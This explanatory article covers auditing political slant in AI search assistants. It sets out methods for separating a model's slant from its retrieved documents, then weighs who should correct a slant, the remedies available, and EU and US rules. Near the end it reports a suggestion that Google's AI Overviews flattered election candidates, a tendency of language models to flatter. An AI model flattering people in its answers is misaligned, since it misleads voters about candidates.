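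On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These obligations include an independent audit at least once a year, Search Engine Journal reports. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers will also be able to request internal data to study systemic risks, including harm to elections and media pluralism. Other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

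It is unclear how far these rules cover ChatGPT's answers when it doesn't search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't count as one, researchers might get data about searches but no internal data on answers given without a search to compare them with.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that vetted researchers can request, including data about recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users. If OpenAI had tested a new retriever this way while keeping the model fixed, the results would be close to those of a source substitution on real users. Under the regulation, commercial reasons don't automatically justify refusing a request, but they can lead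 to stricter conditions on access.

Getting data this way can be slow. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes one of the first requests, which the organisation made after waiting 20 months for the rules to take effect. AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many only read Google's AI summaries.

The European Commission can demand much more access for itself under the EU's AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to require access to a general-purpose model's API, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and to inspect and modify the system's state. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, and can require the company to stop logging their access. But these evaluations are meant to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and auditors can't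 use these powers unless the Commission appoints them.

The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies can ask vendors for system prompts, information about training, results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. The memo advises them to avoid demanding model weights when possible.

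### A worked audit

The main comparison takes four runs. The auditor gives the audited model the documents it normally retrieves, then a balanced set, and gives the same two sets to a reference model from another company. In this invented audit, 0 means equal numbers of left- and right-leaning answers:

| | Retrieved documents | Balanced documents |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model | -0.50 | -0.20 |
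| Reference model | -0.25 | 0.00 |

Replacing both the model and the documents moves the score by 0.50. If the auditor replaces the documents first, the documents account for 0.30 and the model for 0.20. If the auditor replaces the model first, each accounts for 0.25. The split therefore depends on the order of replacement, even though the four scores are the same.

They differ because the model and the documents interact, meaning that their combined effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. Starting from the reference model with balanced documents, switching to the audited model alone moves the score by -0.20. Switching to the retrieved documents alone moves it by -0.25. The sum is -0.45, but switching both moves it by -0.50, so the interaction is

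-0.50 - (-0.20) - (-0.25) + 0.00 = -0.05.

An interaction like this can occur when two models differ in sensitivity. If each model's slant changes in a straight line with the slant of its documents, then

interaction = (audited model's sensitivity - reference model's sensitivity) × (slant of retrieved documents - slant of balanced documents).

Suppose the retrieved documents score -0.50 and the balanced ones score 0. The audited model's sensitivity is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, and the reference model's is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50. The interaction is then 0.10 × -0.50 = -0.05, as before.

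The straight line is only an approximation when a model reads several documents. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) gave each position in the prompt its own weight, and the resulting linear model predicted the slant of new combinations of documents in 17 of 24 settings. On political questions, Llama and Gemma gave more weight to the first documents, so a set with equal numbers from each side may not be balanced in its effect if one side always comes first.

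### What the averaging settles

Shapley values, which can divide an effect among retrieved passages, can also give a single division here. A component's share is the average change it makes over every order in which the auditor could replace the components. With two components there are two orders:

model's share = (0.20 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.225

documents' share = (0.30 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.275.

Adding the instructions as a third component would require eight runs and give six orders to average.

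Averaging solves the problem of order. The shares always add up to the total change of 0.50, and two auditors with the same four scores will get the same answer. But averaging splits the interaction of 0.05 equally between the model and the documents, which is a convention rather than something the auditor measured. Someone could reasonably assign the whole interaction to the audited model because it is the more sensitive one, which would make the shares 0.25 each.

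The averages also differ from the effect of either repair alone. Replacing only the documents would move the score by 0.30, compared with an average of 0.275, and replacing only the model would move it by 0.25, compared with an average of 0.225. The auditor should therefore publish all four scores and treat the shares as a summary of them.

A different reference model can change the shares much more than the order does. The audited model's scores are the same in every row of this table:

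| Reference model's scores (retrieved, balanced) | Model's share | Documents' share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.25, 0.00 | 0.225 | 0.275 | -0.05 |
| -0.45, -0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.00, 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.15 | -0.30 |

In the second row, the reference model leans left almost as much as the audited one, so the model's share is close to zero even though the audited model isn't neutral. In the third row, the reference model doesn't respond to the documents at all, and the documents' share is half what it is in the second row. Zhang and colleagues found that real models also differ widely in how strongly they respond to documents. The auditor should choose the reference model before seeing the results, and preferably repeat the audit with a second one.

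The documents' share can also include slant that the audited model added while searching. Suppose the audited model scores -0.35 on documents that the reference model found with the same search tool. Then 0.15 of the 0.30 depends on which model searched. The other 0.15 is the difference between the reference model's choices and a balanced set, which could come from the search engine, the corpus or the reference model.

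### How uncertain the shares are

If the auditor asks 400 questions and the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, each average has a standard error of 0.6 / √400 = 0.03. Treating the four averages as independent gives these 95% ranges:

- The model's share is 0.225, give or take 0.06.
- The documents' share is 0.275, give or take 0.06.
- The interaction is -0.05, give or take 0.12.

The interaction could easily be zero. The documents' share exceeds the model's by 0.05, but the margin on that difference is about 0.08, so the auditor can't tell which contributed more. Because all four runs use the same questions, their errors aren't independent. A better method is to resample whole questions many times and recalculate the shares each time, which often gives narrower ranges.

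### From results to conclusions

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The slant disappears with balanced documents and reverses when the content is swapped | The answers follow the documents, so the auditor should trace the search |
| The slant stays the same with balanced documents and without the system prompt | Training is the likely source |
| The slant disappears when the auditor removes the whole system prompt | The instructions contribute to it |
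| With balanced documents, the slant appears only when they carry publishers' names | The model prefers some publishers |
| The model's queries return slanted pages, but neutral queries on the same engine don't | The wording of the model's queries adds the slant |
| Neutral queries return slanted pages from a balanced pool | The search engine's ranking adds the slant |
| Replacing only the model or only the documents changes nothing, but replacing both removes the slant | Either can produce the slant without the other |
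| Answers score near zero in normal use but are slanted with balanced documents | The model and its usual documents have opposite slants |
| A closed product's answers are slanted with search off | Pretraining, post-training and hidden instructions cannot be told apart |
| A product's citations are slanted and it hides its search results | The query, the ranking and the choice of pages cannot be told apart |

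Several patterns can occur together, and each conclusion assumes that the test was large enough to detect a meaningful change.

### Common false conclusions

**The search index changed.** Suppose an assistant scores -0.50 on Monday. On Friday the auditor adds an instruction to be neutral, gets -0.40 and credits the instruction. That conclusion is probably wrong if the original instructions also give -0.40 on Friday, while Monday's saved documents still give -0.50. Products can also change in other ways between tests. AlgorithmWatch easily got Google's AI summaries for searches about the German government in September, but got them less often in later tests. It couldn't tell whether Google was responding to its complaint or had another reason.

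**The model was updated.** If rerunning the model on Friday with the documents and instructions saved on Monday gives a clearly different score, the company has probably changed the model or its hidden instructions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record of which model version, configuration and retrieved material produced an answer. Without that record, an outsider can show that the behaviour changed but usually can't prove what the company did.

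**Refusals distorted the comparison.** A large change in the refusal rate is a sign of this problem. In the test with biographies, Gemma 2 9B chose eight men and one woman without documents and refused the other 211 questions. With documents, it chose 169 men and 19 women and refused 32. Counting refusals as zero moves the score from -0.03 to -0.68, so retrieval appears to have created the slant. Retrieval appears to have done nothing if refusals are dropped, because the score then moves only from -0.78 to -0.80. The nine answers given without documents are too few to support either conclusion. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* treats refusal as a separate outcome so that it isn't hidden in the slant score.

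**Two opposite slants can cancel out.** Suppose a model scores -0.30 (left-leaning) with balanced documents, and its usual documents shift the score by +0.30. Its answers then score 0.00, and an auditor who tests only normal use will call the system neutral. If the operator later switches to a more balanced search engine, the answers will start to lean left. An auditor can detect the cancellation by changing either the model or the documents and checking whether the score moves away from zero.

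### How to word a finding

"The slant comes from the model" leaves out what the auditor compared the model with. A finding should name the replacement used for each component, give the uncertainty and list the access the auditor had. It should also describe who appeared to be asking, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that this can change a model's position. For the invented audit, the finding could read:

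> The assistant's answers scored -0.50 (95% interval: -0.56 to -0.44) on 400 questions about US economic policy, asked in English between November 2 and 4, 2026, by a user with no stated identity. Zero means equal numbers of left- and right-leaning answers. The auditor excluded 12 further questions that a model declined to answer in at least one run. Replacing the retrieved documents with a balanced set moved the score to -0.20, a change of 0.30 (0.22 to 0.38). Replacing the model with the named reference model, while keeping the documents, moved it to -0.25, a change of 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33). Replacing both moved it to 0.00. Both the model and the documents therefore contributed to the slant relative to these replacements, but the auditor could not establish which contributed more. Different replacements could give different results. The auditor had API access and saved copies of the retrieved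 documents, but not the system prompt, search logs, model weights or training data. The audit therefore cannot separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and hidden instructions, or explain why the system retrieved those documents.

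## Who should correct the slant

In the invented audit, replacing the documents changed the assistant's score by 0.30, and replacing the model changed it by 0.25. These figures aren't enough to decide who should act, because the operator might be able to add sources within a week, while the developer would need months to retrain the model. The law might also bind only one of them.

Calling a company "responsible" for a slant can mean that its component caused the slant, that the company could reasonably have foreseen it, that the company can correct it most cheaply, or that the company has a legal duty to act. An audit can establish only whether the component caused the slant. As for foresight, a developer who followed the research would have known by 2026 that models favour some outlets by name, but not that a customer would connect the model to a single newspaper's archive. Lawyers and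 economists call the company that can fix a problem most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider", and some would give it the duty to act even if it did nothing to cause the problem, because the problem then costs society less.

### Four cases

| Case | Whose component causes the slant | Who could have foreseen it | Who can probably correct it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model faithfully reports one-sided sources | Whoever chose or ranked the sources | The operator or the search provider | The same company, by adding sources |
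| The model prefers certain outlets | The developer | The developer, by swapping names before release | The developer, if many products use the model |
| The operator supplies a partisan archive on purpose | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Little reliable material exists | Often nobody's | The search provider, which can see how little there is | The search provider and the operator, by warning users |

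Suppose a business newspaper runs an assistant that answers only from its own archive, where most articles on the minimum wage stress costs. The model summarises them accurately. Retraining it to lean the other way would make its summaries less faithful and introduce a slant into every other product built on it. The newspaper could instead add official statistics and outside articles, or tell readers where the answers come from. If the assistant searched the open web, the newspaper might have no control over how results are ranked, and the search provider would be better placed to correct the slant.

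A preference for certain outlets is a trait of the model, and it can differ from what people expect of the company behind it. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for and cited when asked about the 2026 US Senate races. Grok relied heavily on the New York Times, and Claude on Wikipedia. An operator could hide the outlets' names from the model, but it might then cite less reliable ones. If 1,000 operators each spent $5,000 on such a workaround, they would spend $5 million in total, so a $1 million correction by the developer would be cheaper. With only 50 operators, the workarounds would cost $250,000 in total, less than the developer's correction.

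When an operator supplies a partisan archive on purpose, it's easy to show that the operator caused the slant and foresaw it, but it's less clear that the slant needs correcting. A party might load its speeches and manifestos into an assistant for its volunteers, who want the party's own case for its tax plan. The same archive would mislead people if it supplied a product called a neutral election guide. The simplest correction in that case is to change the product's label. A developer could ban partisan archives altogether, but that would also stop a historian from using the model to study the party's speeches.

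Where little reliable material exists, every component may be working normally. Alyukov and colleagues explain most of the chatbots' links to Kremlin-linked sites this way. A search provider can often see that only a few pages match a query and that most of them are copies of one another. The assistant could then report that it found no reliable source, but it would also hold back some true stories that a small outlet was the first to publish.

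### The arguments over who should have the duty

Developers are an obvious choice because they can correct a model once for everyone who uses it, and only they can change its training data. The strongest objection is that requiring a few companies to move their models to a political midpoint would let them or their regulators decide where that midpoint is for thousands of products. Developers also can't see most of the documents that operators add later.

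Operators do see the finished product. They write instructions, choose sources or a search provider, and usually know who their users are. But many are small firms that rent a model through an API. They can't tell the effects of training from those of the developer's hidden instructions, and a model update can undo their corrections. Contracts can help. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies that sell language models to the US government to demand from developers the same documentation they must now give the government. A local newspaper would have much less bargaining power than a federal contractor.

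One search provider can serve many assistants, and only that provider can see which pages its ranking left out. But a duty to balance results would give more editorial power to companies that already have a lot of it. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* reports that Google has more than 80% of the Swiss search market. To balance its results on a referendum, Google would have to decide which arguments belong to each side and how much space a fringe view deserves.

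Publishers wrote the slanted articles, so requiring them to correct the slant would address some slants at their source. But a free press includes newspapers with opinions, and newspapers never agreed to represent the whole debate in someone else's product. Publishers can withdraw their work, though this can create a new slant. Hertweck reports that Britain's competition regulator is requiring that media companies be able to keep their content out of AI summaries. If more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets opted out, the answers might move right even if no model or article changed.

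The remaining option is to let users decide, since people disagree about what is neutral. They could choose an assistant as they choose a newspaper, or ask their assistant for the other side. But they would first have to notice the slant, and in Yang's study the leaning of the cited outlets did not significantly affect users' choices.

Google made a related argument in a Munich court, according to That Privacy Guy's blog post *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world*. AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, had linked two German publishers to scams. Google argued that users could click through and check the sources. On June 12, 2026, the court rejected this defence and held Google directly responsible. But the sources didn't contain the scam claims, so the ruling doesn't decide who is responsible for an accurate summary of slanted sources.

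It seems most sensible to make each party responsible for what it controls. Operators would test the finished product, because they can vary its instructions and often its documents. Developers would publish their models' scores with balanced documents and warn operators before an update. Search providers would give operators and auditors the logs they need to trace a slanted set of results. This arrangement would burden small operators most, because testing costs them nearly as much as it costs large ones, so the amount of testing required should probably grow with the number of users.

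### Remedies and their side effects

Retraining is the only remedy that changes a slant the model learned, and the change reaches every product that uses the new version. But retraining is slow and can create slants on other subjects, as training on economics answers did in Graham and colleagues' experiment. A developer who corrects a model's answers about wages therefore also has to retest it on unrelated subjects.

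An operator can change or restore a model's instructions in minutes. The effect is hard to predict. A neutral instruction weakened Qwen's preference for China, but in Khan and colleagues' tests, instructions not to favour any outlet sometimes backfired. An instruction to present both sides can also make a model give equal space to a claim with almost no evidence.

**Reranking the documents.** FARO, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduce, leaves the model and the search engine alone and changes which of the available documents reach the model, and in what order. It works in three steps:

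1. Retrieve candidate documents separately from two collections, one for each side.
2. Vary the mix of documents at each position in the prompt, record the slant of the answers, and fit a weight for each position. The fit also gives a constant, which includes the model's own slant.
3. Choose documents that are relevant but bring the predicted slant of the answers close to zero.

In the third step, each document gets a score for each position:

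score = relevance - c × w × a,

where a is -1 for a left-leaning document and +1 for a right-leaning one, w is the weight of the position, and c sets the direction and strength of the correction. Suppose a left-leaning article has a relevance of 0.80 and a right-leaning one 0.75, and w is 0.5. Without a correction, the left-leaning article wins. If the answers lean left, c is negative. With c = -0.1, the left-leaning article scores 0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75 and the right-leaning one scores 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80, so the right-leaning article takes the place. FARO tries many values of c and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted slant is within a chosen limit.

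In tests on political and gender questions with four open models, FARO substantially reduced the slant in most settings. The documents it selected were about as relevant as those from a standard optimisation method, which sometimes found no solution.

The limit applies to the average over all questions, so the system could meet it by giving a left-leaning answer about wages and a right-leaning one about rents. Zhao and colleagues accept that meeting the limit doesn't make each answer fair. They also point out that a system that refuses every question has a slant of zero. The method needs relevant, labelled documents from both sides, so it can do little where reliable material is scarce.

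*Debias RAG* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, DebiasRAG, which adds text to the prompt to counter a bias. It starts from a library of biased statements. When a user asks a question, the system finds the statements closest to the question and swaps words in them, such as a gender or an occupation, to produce counter-statements. It pools these with any ordinary search results and discards whatever is too similar to the biased statements. It then ranks the rest by relevance to the question and distance from the biased statements, and puts the top few in the prompt.

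On standard tests of stereotypes, DebiasRAG was highly competitive with methods that retrain the model. To use it, the operator doesn't need a collection of fair documents or access to the model's weights. However, the tested models included GPT-2 and OPT, which are several years old, and current assistants may respond differently. A few models also responded badly to this kind of material in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

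The method would be difficult to extend to politics. Changing one word can reverse a stereotype about women drivers, but reversing "rent caps keep families in their homes" produces a new factual claim that needs its own evidence. A system that generated such claims automatically could fill the prompt with falsehoods. The similarity filter might also remove an article that quotes a prejudiced remark to refute it.

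**Tilting the retriever against the model.** An operator can also offset the model's slant by supplying documents that lean the other way, either by retraining the retriever, as Kim and colleagues did, or by reranking. Suppose the slant of the answers, R, depends on the slant of the documents, E, as follows:

R = 0.5E - 0.20.

With balanced documents, the answers score -0.20. If the operator raises E to +0.40 by retrieving 70 right-leaning documents for every 30 left-leaning ones, the answers score zero. The model hasn't changed, so it would still score -0.20 with balanced documents. Users who check the citations may also find a rightward slant that the answers don't have.

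The correction holds only while the equation does. This table shows what happens if the operator keeps the same settings after something else changes:

| What changes | Calculation | Slant of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.40 - 0.20 | 0.00 |
| A new model has no slant with balanced documents | 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.00 | +0.20 |
| A new model responds less to its documents | 0.1 × 0.40 - 0.20 | -0.16 |
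| The corpus gains right-leaning articles, and E rises to +0.70 | 0.5 × 0.70 - 0.20 | +0.15 |

In the second row, a developer has fixed the model, and the old correction now creates a slant in the opposite direction. In the third, the answers would still be at -0.10 even if every document in the set leaned right, much as Kim and colleagues found with Qwen 2 7B. Changes to the corpus matter less with FARO, which sets the mix of documents directly, unless one side has too few relevant documents. Any operator who uses a tilt should record its size and remeasure the answers after each update to the model or the corpus.

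### Disclosing a slant that nobody can fully remove

Many people argue that full neutrality is unattainable, and that companies should disclose their products' slant before they try to correct it. Every short answer leaves something out, and reasonable people disagree about which position counts as neutral. A company that corrects its assistant has to choose one such position, and calling the result "neutral" can hide that choice. Hertweck makes a similar point about AI summaries in Switzerland, where Google and Bing cite different sources on the same referendum, so neither company's selection is the only possible one.

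Some slants are less acceptable than others, even when people disagree about the exact neutral point. Suppose that three reasonable definitions put it at -0.10, 0 and +0.10, on a scale where lower scores are further left. An assistant that scores -0.50 leans left by all three, so moving it right doesn't require settling the dispute. Once it reaches -0.05, it leans right by one definition and left by the other two. Any further correction would favor some definitions over others, so disclosing the slant becomes the better remedy.

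Disclosure is also quick, since an operator can publish its instructions, sources and slant score without waiting for a new model. But it does little for people who never read the notice, and a general warning that AI can be biased doesn't show which way an answer leans. A notice that the assistant answers only from a business newspaper, whose articles mostly stress the costs of higher wages, would be much more useful. Such a notice may be enough for a partisan archive that an operator chose openly, but disclosure alone wouldn't be a good reason to leave out sources that a search assistant could easily include.

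### The US order on ideological neutrality

US rules on ideological slant cover the language models that federal agencies buy. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty would apply well to subjects with little reliable material. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

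The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on December 11, 2025. It directs vendors seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias, the Washington Examiner reported in *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies to comply, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence*.

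The order doesn't explicitly distinguish a model's slant from that of its sources. The word "intentionally" partly separates the two, because a developer whose model faithfully summarises one-sided pages hasn't put a partisan judgement into it. But a slant that the model picked up by accident in pretraining would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason. Agencies can request system prompts and training information, which could help them tell an intended slant from an accidental one but wouldn't show which documents a product retrieved.

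### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties by role. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training content. The documentation must describe, where applicable, how the provider looked for biases in the training data. Because this only requires a record of methods, a provider could comply with a model that leans strongly to one side. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's definition of these risks includes serious harm to society as a whole but doesn't mention political slant.

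Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at a modification that uses roughly one third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Rewriting a system prompt or adding an archive involves no training, so by this measure it wouldn't make an operator the provider of a model, however much it slanted the answers.

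The Act comes closest to separating the two kinds of slant in its rules for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Organisations that use the systems in their work, which the Act calls deployers, must ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Input data includes data that a system acquires directly and uses to produce its output, which would seem to cover retrieved documents. The provider would then be responsible for the training data and the deployer for the retrieved documents it controls.

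Few of the systems discussed here are likely to count as high-risk. The category includes systems intended to influence election outcomes or how people vote, so a party's persuasion chatbot might qualify, but an ordinary news assistant probably wouldn't. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk duties, so an operator has to check which date applies to its system.

### The Digital Services Act and AI search

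The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties can cover AI search. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission concluded that a chatbot that pulls live results from the internet functions as a search engine. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. OpenAI's duties start in January 2027. Google Search has had these duties since 2023, and AI Overviews are part of its results page.

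The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's search from its other functions, and the product is hard to classify. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid because it also has platform features, such as custom applications and persistent conversations.

Companies with these duties must assess the risks their services pose to elections, public debate, non-discrimination and media pluralism, among other things. Article 34 covers risks from how people use a service and from the design or functioning of the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems" (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). The assessment must also consider regional and linguistic differences, and the company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art.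 11 — 48)*). An auditor who found that an assistant cited more state propaganda in Russian than in Latvian could therefore point to the part of the assessment that should have covered it.

The law doesn't distinguish a model's slant from that of its sources, so a large search service has to deal with a serious risk whichever part of the service creates it. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment can extend from the training data to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. This makes it harder for a company to blame its model's training or the web, but the law doesn't require the company to be neutral. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that companies have to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and consider how those measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. The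 law would allow very different remedies for the same slant, from using more varied sources to changing the model.

It also leaves out most of the operators in the four cases. The business newspaper and the party with its own archive would have far fewer than 45 million users. A large search service would have to assess its model's preference for certain outlets if that preference threatened media pluralism, but a small one using the same model would not have to.

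### AI Overviews in the German and Swiss votes

Google develops the model behind AI Overviews, writes its instructions and ranks the pages the model uses, so it is responsible for correcting a slant in this product. It still has to know where the slant arises to fix it.

Before the September 2026 elections in three German states, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, sent Google almost 4,500 election queries through an interface for researchers that exists because of the DSA. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google's summaries drew on a narrow range of sources, with almost half of the links leading to fewer than ten. An unusually large number went to YouTube, which Google owns. The other leading sources included public broadcasters, Wikipedia, and the websites of governments and parties. *KI und Demokratie*, by Spielkamp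 and Helming of AlgorithmWatch (2026), adds that some summaries offered a kind of voting recommendation.

AlgorithmWatch found that Google showed summaries much less often for election questions than for non-political ones, and the pattern was hard to explain. Questions about polls never produced a summary, while questions about parties and candidates did 40% to 50% of the time. Google also showed fewer summaries about the election in Saxony-Anhalt than about those in Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. This uneven pattern could favour one side even if every summary were balanced, though the figures don't show that it did.

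AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch and the University of Zurich studied search results about a referendum on limiting Switzerland's population to 10 million, which voters rejected in June 2026. They ran 192,976 searches on Google and Bing, using neutral terms as well as names favoured by each side. About one search in four returned an AI summary. Hertweck reports that 78 web pages supplied more than half of the roughly 940,000 references in these summaries. The wording of one frequently cited article could therefore affect thousands of answers. This concentration alone doesn't show a slant, since the 78 pages could have covered both sides well. The comparison between the search engines is also uneven, because Bing almost stopped returning summaries within days, possibly after detecting the automated searches.

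The German study's clearest finding about slant is that the summaries often described candidates' positions favourably. AlgorithmWatch suggests that this may come from language models' tendency to flatter. That is plausible, but the summaries may instead have repeated praise from party websites, which were among the main sources and naturally favour their own candidates.

Google replied that its AI search features show high-quality information from diverse sources, rest on its core ranking and safety systems, and aim to be neutral and objective. According to Reuter, AlgorithmWatch found this reply noncommittal, and it doesn't explain why the summaries praised candidates. Google could find out by replacing the parties' pages with neutral profiles of the same candidates and regenerating the summaries. If the praise disappeared, Google should change which pages the model reads. If it remained,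 Google should change the model or its instructions.
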